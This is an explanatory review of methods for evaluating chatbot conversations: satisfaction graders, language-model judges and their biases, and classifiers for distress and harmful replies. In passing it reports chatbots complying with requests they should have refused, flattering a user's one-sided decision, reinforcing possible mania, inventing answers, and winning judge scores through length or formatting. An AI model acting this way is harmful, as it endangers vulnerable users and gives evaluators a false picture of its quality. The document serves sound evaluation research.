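The figure for neutral messages matters most because there were so many of them. If it means that a quarter of the messages labeled neutral expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the grader missed these feelings in about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as it flagged. It would still be useful for finding examples of frustrated users, but not for estimating how many there are.

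Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one at Google, while good replies outnumbered bad ones by at least three to one in ChatGPT. The users, tasks and graders all differed. Google's grader looked for emotional language, so it would probably count a developer who calmly moved on to the next step as neutral, even though the human raters' rules would count that person as satisfied. The figures are more useful for comparing two versions of the same chatbot, with the same grader and similar users and tasks, because neither ratio is an absolute measure of how many users are happy.

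### Useful for studying users, noisy for training

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so many of its users were testing the models. The researchers sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, saying a reply is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

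Feedback is very common by this definition, appearing in the user's second message in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. But a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative feedback, even though a user may be happy with the plot when asking for this. Changing what one wants after seeing a first draft is a normal part of working with a chatbot.

Human annotators could apply these categories fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.74 for distinguishing praise, negative feedback and no feedback. GPT-4o-mini did much worse. When it labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. It found 69% in an easier test on short extracts that always ended in feedback. A developer who validated the grader only on such extracts would greatly overestimate how much feedback it catches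 in real logs.

Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good reply. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and, in LMSYS, of lower quality. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A grader could correctly label such a user as satisfied, but a developer who treated satisfaction as quality would then reward the harmful reply.

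Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took replies that had drawn negative feedback, had GPT-4o-mini write new ones either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models on the results. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered it from 28.0 to 23.4 on a harder one. The researchers suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess unstated wishes, which may make it worse at following precise instructions. Complaints can therefore show what users want without being good training data.

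### A test against users' own reports

The studies of developers' prompts and of WildChat compared graders mainly with other people's readings of the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used an existing dataset in which people had marked the replies that dissatisfied them in their own ChatGPT conversations. The researchers tested whether a grader could find the messages that users wrote immediately after those replies. The English data contained 107 dialogues and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) followed a dissatisfying reply.

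They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a grader scores every message for likely dissatisfaction and a developer flags the highest-scoring ones first. As the developer flags more messages, recall (the share of dissatisfied users caught) rises, but precision (the share of flags that are correct) usually falls. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect grader would get 100%, while random scores would get about 17.8%, the prevalence of dissatisfaction.

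The table shows results for three of the methods, as percentages. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. GPT-5.1 received only instructions, plus two examples in some runs. The outlier method used no labels and flagged text whose embedding lay far from its neighbours.

| What the grader read | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 (better of two prompts) | Outlier method (OpenAI embeddings) |
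|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply only | 32.0 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| User's next message only | 33.1 | 26.1 | 20.0 |
| Reply and next message | 33.0 | 20.7 | 27.5 |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

Even the best result, about 33%, means that on average roughly two flags in three would be false alarms. BERT-small did nearly as well when given only the chatbot's reply, so the user's reaction added little. GPT-5.1 did only about eight points better than chance, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because it answered yes or no instead of giving a score, and this measure rewards a fine-grained ranking.

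Many of the messages don't put the user's feelings into words, so a human reader couldn't infer satisfaction from them either. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received them and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the reply as dissatisfying, although asking for more looks like a sign of enjoying the list.

A change in how a user writes sometimes reveals dissatisfaction. The outlier method improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it used the user's previous message as well as the next one. In one case, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop and followed the reply with the single word "SHORTER", which means little without the earlier request. Dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect with this context averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that stood out without it, and they differed more in style from the user's previous message. But the extra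 context didn't help BERT-small or GPT-5.1 much, if at all.

These differences are uncertain because the sample is small. Each test set held roughly 250 messages, about 44 of them labeled as dissatisfied, and the researchers averaged the results over five random splits. Messages from one dialogue could appear in both the training and test data, which may have helped the trained models. The top scores are the best of 48 combinations of method and input, so some of their lead may be due to chance.

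The advantage of reading the previous message didn't reappear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but the researchers had only 20, 6 and 26 dialogues in those languages. In one Japanese example, a user repeated a request and corrected the chatbot without being dissatisfied. The study is good evidence that users often show only subtle signs of dissatisfaction in what they write, but weak evidence about which method detects it best.

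### Judging a conversation by its ending

Another approach is to read only the end of a conversation, where users may say whether they got what they needed. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, did this for Crisis Text Line, an American service where trained volunteers text with people in distress. The counsellors were human, but developers could apply the same method to chatbots. A small language model, Gemma 2, read the last six turns and rated the conversation's ending from 1 to 5. High scores meant the person seemed calmer and supported, and low scores meant continued distress or an abrupt departure.

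Judging a conversation by its ending takes little compute and captures change better than averaging over all messages would. If someone writes in despair for half an hour and then says they feel able to sleep, the conversation went better than the average of their messages would suggest. But this method ignores everything before the ending. Conversations in the study's main dataset averaged 28 messages, so the judge could miss a serious mistake in the middle if the person was polite at the end.

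One of the researchers checked the scores by reading 50 pairs of conversations and choosing which conversation in each pair had ended better. The researcher agreed with the judge on 47 pairs (94%). But the scores in each pair differed by at least two points, so the check excluded pairs that were harder to tell apart. It also relied on one person who knew the project, because the data was too sensitive to show to outside annotators.

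The researchers also checked the judge's scores against the counsellors' behaviour. Counsellors who suspect that someone has stopped replying send standard phrases such as "haven't heard from you". The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with this sign of disengagement, and 94% of the disengaged conversations scored 3 or lower. The 94% figure is less impressive given that 48% of all conversations in the main dataset also scored that low. The judge's input may also have included the standard phrases in the last six turns, so the two measures may partly rest on the same words.

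A third result suggests that the scores aren't just noise. The service assigns people to counsellors at random, and a counsellor's average score in one set of 25 conversations correlated at 0.45 with their average in another 25. Some counsellors consistently got better endings, perhaps because they helped people more or because they were better at drawing out thanks before saying goodbye. None of these checks involved asking the people in distress how they felt, so the scores are best treated as a measure of how the written conversations end.

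### What silence hides

A next-message grader can't label a reply that has no next message. About a third of the conversations in Google's logs contained only one user message, and the last reply in every longer conversation also went unanswered. Users normally leave a chatbot without a word, whereas in crisis counselling, someone vanishing mid-conversation is cause for concern.

A user who leaves satisfied after learning how long to boil an egg produces the same transcript as one who decides another attempt isn't worth the trouble and gives up, or one who leaves content with a wrong answer.

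Users who give up after a bad reply are common enough to distort the results. When Saito and colleagues prepared their English data, they had to exclude 50 of 157 dialogues because the user had left immediately after a dissatisfying reply. Their test therefore covered only dissatisfied users who kept typing, and a grader in real use would miss those who left.

Dissatisfied users who leave without complaining can reverse a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose the old version dissatisfies 150 of 1,000 users, of whom 100 complain and 50 leave. The new version dissatisfies 180 of 1,000, but its replies are so long and confident that only 60 complain and the other 120 leave. Even a perfect next-message grader would record a drop in complaints from 10% to 6%, although dissatisfaction rose from 15% to 18%.

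Satisfied users also leave without comment, so treating every silent departure as a failure would be no better. A developer could ask a random sample of silent users whether they got what they needed. The replies would help to separate satisfied users from those who gave up, although some users wouldn't answer and those the chatbot had misled would still say yes.

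## Language models as judges of whole conversations

A language-model judge assesses the chatbot's replies directly, so it can score a conversation even if the user leaves without responding. A next-message grader would have nothing to label in that case. However, the judge's score reflects its own standards, which may differ from the user's.

### Three ways to get a verdict

With a pointwise judge, which grades one conversation at a time, most of the developer's work goes into the prompt. Türkmen and Keleş (2026), in *Whom to Trust?*, published the prompt they used to grade a shopping assistant on Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. In outline, it contains:

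1. A role: the judge is an impartial expert evaluator.
2. The material: the assistant's own instructions, the customer's question, similar questions and answers that the assistant retrieved from past customers, and its final answer.
3. The standards: the answer must address the question using only the retrieved material. If that material is no help, the assistant should say it doesn't know.
4. Ten graded examples.
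5. The output: short written analyses, then a yes or no on whether the customer is satisfied and, if not, one of four reasons.

A judge of whole conversations would get the full transcript instead of a single question and answer.

Pairwise comparison is harder with two whole conversations than with two replies to the same message, because the users' later messages differ too, and one user may have been easier to help. The developer usually runs the judge twice, reversing the order of the conversations the second time. If the judge picks the same conversation both times, that conversation wins. Otherwise, the result is a tie. A chatbot with 60 wins, 15 ties and 25 losses has a win rate of 67.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

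To see how rubric scoring works, take an invented rubric for Tom's request for a resignation letter:

| Criterion | Points | Did Tom's chatbot do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether he has savings or another job | 5 | No |
| Suggests checking his notice period and any money owed | 7 | No |
| Drafts a clear, polite letter | 4 | Yes |
| Praises the decision after hearing only one side | −4 | Yes |

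The chatbot earns 4 − 4 = 0 of 16 possible points, or 0%, although a pointwise judge gave the same conversation 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. The score depends heavily on who writes the rubric. The chatbot would have earned full marks on a rubric written by someone who cared only about the letter.

A developer can also combine a judge of single turns with a judge of the whole conversation. Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) show why both are useful in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*. In their example, a driver asks for a route without toll roads, then for one without highways, and the assistant keeps proposing the same highway. Each reply sounds reasonable, but after eight turns the assistant has met only one of the driver's nine goals. The paper's judge labels the failures in each exchange, such as a missed constraint, then scores the finished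 conversation from 0 to 2 on four qualities.

### Position, length and style

A judge with position bias favours a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers can detect this by showing the judge every pair of replies in both orders. An unbiased judge that always chose a winner would pick the reply shown first half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. The first reply's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. The difference was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again.

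*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found much less position bias. When shown two identical replies, none of the five judges tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But identical replies are easy to recognise as a tie, so this test may miss a bias that appears when a judge has to choose between different replies of similar quality.

Language models can be strongly biased by the order in which they see two whole conversations. Züfle and colleagues gave small open models pairs of conversations, each 25 minutes or longer, and two of the models picked the conversation they saw first about 90% of the time. Repeating each comparison with the order reversed stops such a judge from favouring either chatbot, but it turns most comparisons into ties, so the developer learns very little about which chatbot is better.

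To isolate the effects of length and formatting, Soumik wrote pairs of replies that an unbiased judge should rate as equal. In some pairs, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, one reply used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, while the other gave the same content in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted reply, minus the share in which it chose the other.

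| Judge | Bias towards longer replies | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The judges preferred markdown far more strongly than people did. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. A new model could therefore score higher because it uses more bullet points, even if its content is no better.

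Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. They correlated the difference in length between two ordinary replies with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, the most biased towards length in Soumik's test. But ordinary replies also differ in many other ways, which can mask a preference for longer text, so Soumik's controlled pairs are better evidence about the bias.

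A judge may also favour its own text or that of a related model. Researchers test for this by comparing its scores for replies from models in its own family with other judges' scores for the same replies, adjusting for how lenient each judge is overall. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, the bias was only 0.4 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the small model Gemma-4B overrated its own medical answers by nearly 11 points, while models in the Llama family showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the reply followed an instruction.

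### Agreement depends on the question

Language-model judges agree with people best when the question is narrow and the text contains the answer. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), contributors recorded 452 spoken conversations with AI models and wrote 1,712 yes-or-no criteria for the final replies, such as whether a reply avoids mentioning leather products. All six judges tested agreed closely with human graders. The judges assessed only the text of the last reply, so the result is not evidence that they can assess the rest of the conversation.

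Other researchers have asked broader questions:

- Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested AI agents that use software tools to answer a request and two follow-ups. One judge decided whether each request had been fully met, and another scored the conversation on five aspects of quality.
- *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) has a judge rate conversations with coding agents for naturalness and coherence.
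- Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a bot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. A judge and three people scored its answers to 43 questions for correctness and for groundedness, meaning whether the policy documents supported the answer.

| What the judge decided | Source | Kappa with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final reply met a specific criterion | Gosai and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.87 |
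| Naturalness of a coding conversation | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.70 |
| Whether a request was fully met | Gholami and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Four qualities of an in-car conversation | Negi and colleagues | 0.68 |
| Five aspects of dialogue quality | Gholami and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Coherence of a coding conversation | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.51 |
| Groundedness of a policy answer | Farinas and colleagues | 0.40 |
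| Correctness of a policy answer | Farinas and colleagues | 0.14 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses and others don't. Disagreement among people about correctness doesn't fully explain the lowest figure, since the three human raters had an average kappa of 0.60 with one another on that question. The judge was also more lenient, giving the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2, compared with the raters' 1.24.

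When Farinas and colleagues ran a full-precision version of the same small model on another service, its answers improved and the kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, although the judge and the questions were the same. Both figures are rough because there were only 43 questions, but a developer who validates a judge on one version of a chatbot can't assume that it will be as accurate on a cheaper one.

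Judges' rankings can also change with the kind of question. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 when it predicted which reply human experts preferred and 0.88 when it identified which reply was objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B was the fifth-best of the 21 judges on the experts' preferences and the second-worst on correctness. Judges can also struggle with questions that require specialist knowledge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that judges picked the same reply as dietitians 68% of the time and as clinical psychologists 64% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

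Some reports that model judges match or beat people rest on an uneven comparison. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five experts on 89.3% of cases about whether a speaker had kept to an assigned role, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time. But a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare the judge with an individual expert, measuring both against the majority of the other experts. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examines judges of software texts, also warns that merging labels from people who disagree can make judges seem to match or surpass them.

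A judge that is often wrong about single conversations may still rank chatbots well. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* had a kappa of only 0.51, but when people clearly rated one system above another, it ranked the two in the same order 84.3% of the time. This works if the judge's errors average out over many conversations, but not if they favour one system, for example because it uses more markdown.

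### High quality scores, unfinished tasks

*ToolTurns* shows that two plausible measures of the same conversations can rank models very differently. Its quality score is a weighted average of correctness (30%), consistency, relevance and efficiency (20% each) and adaptability (10%). Task success is the share of requests that a judge considered fully met. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.23 across nine models and 2,620 problems. This correlation is imprecise with so few models, but some of the reversals in rank are large.

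| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Consistency | 0.924 | 0.898 |
| Relevance | 0.771 | 0.788 |
| Efficiency | 0.696 | 0.604 |
| Adaptability | 0.802 | 0.908 |
| Weighted quality score | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| Task success | 56.3% | 69.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of the nine models but the second-lowest task success. It scored higher than Opus 4.8 on quality only because of efficiency, which added 0.2 × (0.696 − 0.604) = 0.018 to the difference. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls and sometimes gave up on a request. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 for quality but met none of the three requests.

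The success figures also come from a language model rather than from users. That judge is given only the tool results for the current request, so it may wrongly fail an agent that reuses something it found earlier. Its verdicts matched human judgments more closely than the quality judge's did, which makes success the stronger of the two measures, but neither should replace the other.

### Participants' ratings and a stopwatch

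The tests above compared judges with outside raters. In their September 2026 study, Züfle and colleagues also used participants' ratings of their own conversations. The recorded conversations between strangers come from a collection called CANDOR, and the researchers combined the survey answers for each one into a success score from 0 to 1.

The judges were all small open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, and the researchers tested each one pointwise and pairwise. Some prompts asked directly for a score from 0 to 10, and others asked for a summary or answers to survey questions first. The best rank correlation with participants' ratings, 0.32, came from a judge that listened to the audio and summarised the conversation before scoring it. The best judge that read transcripts reached 0.28. Both figures come from each model's best prompt, so they somewhat overstate the judges'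 performance.

The judges could tell very good conversations from very bad ones. When the researchers paired the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, the best judges scored the more successful one higher about 94% of the time. Choosing the longer transcript was right 83.2% of the time. But 92% of the conversations fell between these extremes. On a sample of more typical pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time.

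One of these judges, Qwen3.5-27B, did much better in *MultiTalk* (2026), where its scores for other conversations had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.77 with outside raters' scores. This is probably in part because those conversations came from five AI models of differing quality, which makes them easier to rank. But the difference also fits the idea that judges are better at detecting what an observer would notice than what a participant felt.

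Züfle and colleagues then tested the same models on 200 phone-style calls from the Voice Arena collection. In each call, a caller booked a flight for two people or moved one passenger to another flight, speaking to either a human agent or one of four AI systems. Outside raters listened to pairs of calls and chose which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human. The researchers also tested a rule that always chose the shorter call.

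| Agreement with the raters' majority | Handled the task better | Sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
| A human rater, compared with the other raters | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst judge | 38.4% | 37.9% |

On the task question, no judge did better than a rule based only on conversation length, and only one did better on humanness. Participants' hidden feelings can't explain this failure, because the human raters couldn't see them either and still agreed well with each other. The researchers didn't test the strongest commercial models, so the results are weak evidence about those. But the results show why a developer should compare any judge with a trivial rule. Longer conversations tended to be better when strangers were getting to know each other, and shorter ones when callers were changing a flight, so the right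 rule also depends on the setting.

### Putting judges on one scale

Different judges use different parts of the scale, so a 7 from one may mean the same as an 8 from another. Züfle and colleagues propose running every new judge on the same 32 CANDOR conversations, whose participants' ratings are known, and adjusting its scores to have the same mean and spread as those ratings. The formula is

calibrated score = human mean + human spread × (raw score − judge's mean) / judge's spread,

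where "spread" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. On the 32 conversations, the participants' ratings have a mean of 0.785 and a spread of 0.094. Suppose judge A gives these conversations an average of 6 with a spread of 1.5, and judge B gives them an average of 8 with a spread of 0.5. Judge A then scores a new conversation 7.5 and judge B scores it 8.5. Each score is one spread above that judge's mean, so both become 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879.

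Calibration aligns the scales but can't improve a judge's ranking of conversations. It multiplies every score from one judge by the same positive number and adds a constant, so the order of the conversations stays the same. A judge with a rank correlation of 0.32 before calibration still has 0.32 afterwards. Even a judge that scored conversations at random would have a realistic mean and spread after calibration.

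For the same reason, the best prediction of what the participants would say is lower than 0.879. If the ordinary correlation between judge and participants were also 0.32, the best prediction for a conversation one spread above the judge's mean would be 0.785 + 0.32 × 0.094 = 0.815, much closer to the average.

When the researchers applied the CANDOR calibration to the Voice Arena calls, the average distance between different judges' score distributions fell by 64% to 80%. This is useful when two research groups use different judges, but it doesn't make any of the scores more accurate. Correcting a chatbot's average score for known judge errors is a different task.

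### HealthBench and longer answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests medical answers with rubrics. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language-model judge decides which criteria the chatbot's final reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, as in Tom's rubric.

OpenAI's researchers validated the judge, GPT-4.1, by having physicians decide whether replies met some of the same criteria. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was about 0.71 out of a maximum of 1. In five of the seven subject areas, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician agreed with colleagues. This supports using the judge to apply the rubrics, but it doesn't show that patients who get high-scoring answers make better decisions.

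Long answers have an advantage on such tests because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Gosai and colleagues found that models with longer replies met more criteria, even though some criteria penalised unwanted content. They read replies from the Gemini models and concluded that these models scored highly mainly because their answers were better, so a link between length and score isn't always a sign of gaming the test.

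OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the August update of that model, adjusts HealthBench scores for length. To set the size of the adjustment, the company ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and measured how scores changed. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, a version about clinicians' own uses of chatbots, each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers averaging 2,894 characters, so its adjusted score is

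56.6 − 1.47 × (2,894 − 2,000) / 500 = 56.6 − 2.6 = 54.0.

Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. On the original HealthBench, that rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0. Its improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, grew from 1.2 points to 3.6.

The adjustment reduces the benefit of padding, but it penalizes every character equally, so a useful warning about a drug interaction receives the same penalty as a polite closing paragraph of the same length. It is therefore useful to read both the raw and adjusted scores along with the average length, all of which OpenAI reports.

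### When judges and users disagree

Trendyol's assistant answers questions about products, and customers can click thumbs up or down. Türkmen and Keleş compared these ratings with judges' verdicts in a study of about 150,000 interactions. Customers were satisfied in 77.2% of cases, while the four judges' estimates ranged from 65.0% to 80.6%. The best judge agreed with the customer 75.0% of the time, less than the 77.2% that a grader would have achieved by always answering "satisfied". The judges' kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.27, so they agreed with individual customers more than chance would predict, but not by much.

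They also gave different reasons for dissatisfaction:

| Reason, as a share of dissatisfied cases | Customers | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 62.3% | 37.4% to 59.1% |
| Unclear | 15.7% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Misleading or incorrect | 14.2% | 39.2% to 62.0% |
| Irrelevant | 7.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% |

Much of this disagreement arises because the judges had access to the retrieved answers, which the customers didn't see, and could detect when the assistant had invented something. When the retrieved material had little to do with the question, 61.1% of customers were still satisfied, while the judges' estimates ranged from 35% to 53%. Those answers may well have been poor, but the judges were supposed to report whether the customer was satisfied.

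The prompt adds to the confusion by telling the judge to reward the assistant for saying it doesn't know when a customer makes a request of the seller, such as asking for a product in red. That reply may be correct for a bot that can't place orders, but rewarding it is an odd way to define customer satisfaction. For such commands and requests, two of the judges counted about 88% of customers as satisfied, when the real figure was 73.7%. A developer who relied on the judges would put too much effort into fixing factual errors and too little into the incomplete answers that customers complained about most.

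A similar dispute arose when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026 and thousands of users protested that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. In March, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reported a test of this claim. Keeman and Keeman sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, such as grief and loneliness, and repeated each ten-turn conversation five times. A language-model judge scored all 2,100 replies. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, with no statistically significant difference, although the judge did record changes in how the models handled crises and gave advice.

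Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misidentified what had changed. The data rules out a large fall in this judge's empathy score, but doesn't show that the score measures what users felt they had lost. The judge is a commercial product of the first author's company, and the researchers hadn't yet checked it against human experts. It defines empathy as emotional attunement, validation and reflecting the user's feelings, so a formulaic reply that does all three might score as well as one that a user finds warm.

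The researchers also used the models through OpenAI's developer interface, with a short instruction to be supportive, rather than through ChatGPT, where users had grown attached to GPT-4o. They didn't ask any of those users to rate the replies. A direct test of the complaint would have former GPT-4o users talk to the old and new models without knowing which was which, then say which seemed to understand them.

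## Classifiers for distress, dependence and harmful replies

A score for helpfulness or empathy isn't enough when the user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A developer needs to know both whether the user may be at risk and whether the reply was acceptable. Here, the sleeplessness and sense of invincibility could be signs of mania. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest, but it acknowledged that ChatGPT might treat the claim as play and reinforce it by exploring the idea.

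Developers respond differently to flagged replies and flagged users. In August 2025, OpenAI was using classifiers to block replies that went against its models' safety training. It also looked for users who were planning to hurt other people and sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. A false alarm can therefore block a harmless reply or expose a private conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI said that some replies that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated their severity.

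### From a written taxonomy to a label

Both tasks start with a written guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. It describes the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies OpenAI considers ideal or undesirable. Turning such a guide into labels takes several rounds of work, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The study covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

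1. **Draft the categories.** The researchers, one of them a psychiatrist, read the logs and wrote 53 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient.
2. **Test and rewrite them.** They labelled sample messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and revised the definitions where the labels differed. After three rounds they had 28 codes, each with examples of messages that did and didn't fit.
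3. **Score every message.** The model Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and rated from 0 to 10 how well it fitted a code.
4. **Choose a cut-off.** For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match. The researchers raised this to 9 for codes about suicide, self-harm and violence because they wanted fewer false alarms.

How a category is defined can affect the result more than the choice of model does. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. It found that 0.21% of conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. Neither definition is wrong, and a headline about "mental health conversations" could be based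 on either.

A grader of replies also depends on its taxonomy, so its score measures whether replies comply with the developer's policy, not how they affect the user. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot developed by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. They counted a conversation about self-harm as a failure if Ash gave no crisis resources. After one of these failures, the user wrote in feedback that they had wanted to cut themselves that morning, but that the urge went away after talking to Ash.

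The feedback doesn't prove that the user was safer, and a hotline number might still have been useful later. But a grader that checks only for crisis resources would give this conversation the same label as one that left the user feeling worse. A chatbot that gave a hotline number to everyone who mentioned sadness could also get a perfect score from this grader, even if it drove people away.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most evaluations in the field have focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, also covers everyday matters such as difficult relationships.

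### When the signs are rare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose this is exactly right, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. This is what it would do with a million messages:

| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
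| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. A developer who reported the raw number of flags would overstate the true number of messages by a factor of 11. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.991%.

Trends are just as unreliable. If an update to the classifier lowered its specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, the number of flags would nearly double, even though users hadn't changed. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a very rare disease.

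False alarms can also make the chatbot's replies look safer than they are. Suppose the developer grades only replies to messages that the detector flagged, and the chatbot handles 30 of the 90 real cases badly. It replies acceptably to all 1,000 false alarms, because those users had ordinary questions. The measured failure rate is 30 out of 1,090, or 2.8%, but the rate among the 90 users who showed signs of psychosis or mania is 33%. The calculation leaves out the 10 cases that the detector missed, which may be the ones where the signs were subtle and the chatbot missed them too.

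A test set with many positive cases can make a classifier look more precise than it would be where such cases are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter detected psychosis with 96% sensitivity, 99% specificity and 94% precision. Judging from the error counts, roughly one in seven test examples involved psychosis. If only 0.01% of messages did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 1%.

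### OpenAI's October 2025 results

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had contributed to its research by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or advising on the approach. Later that month, the company published estimates of how common signs of distress were, automated scores for the replies, and clinicians' judgments.

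| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated compliance score, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
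| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Number of replies in the clinicians' comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |

The newsletter Platformer multiplied the weekly rates by ChatGPT's 800 million users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some users are in more than one group. The counts depend on how accurate the classifiers are, but OpenAI's post doesn't give their sensitivity or specificity, or any correction for false alarms. OpenAI calls the rates initial estimates that may change materially.

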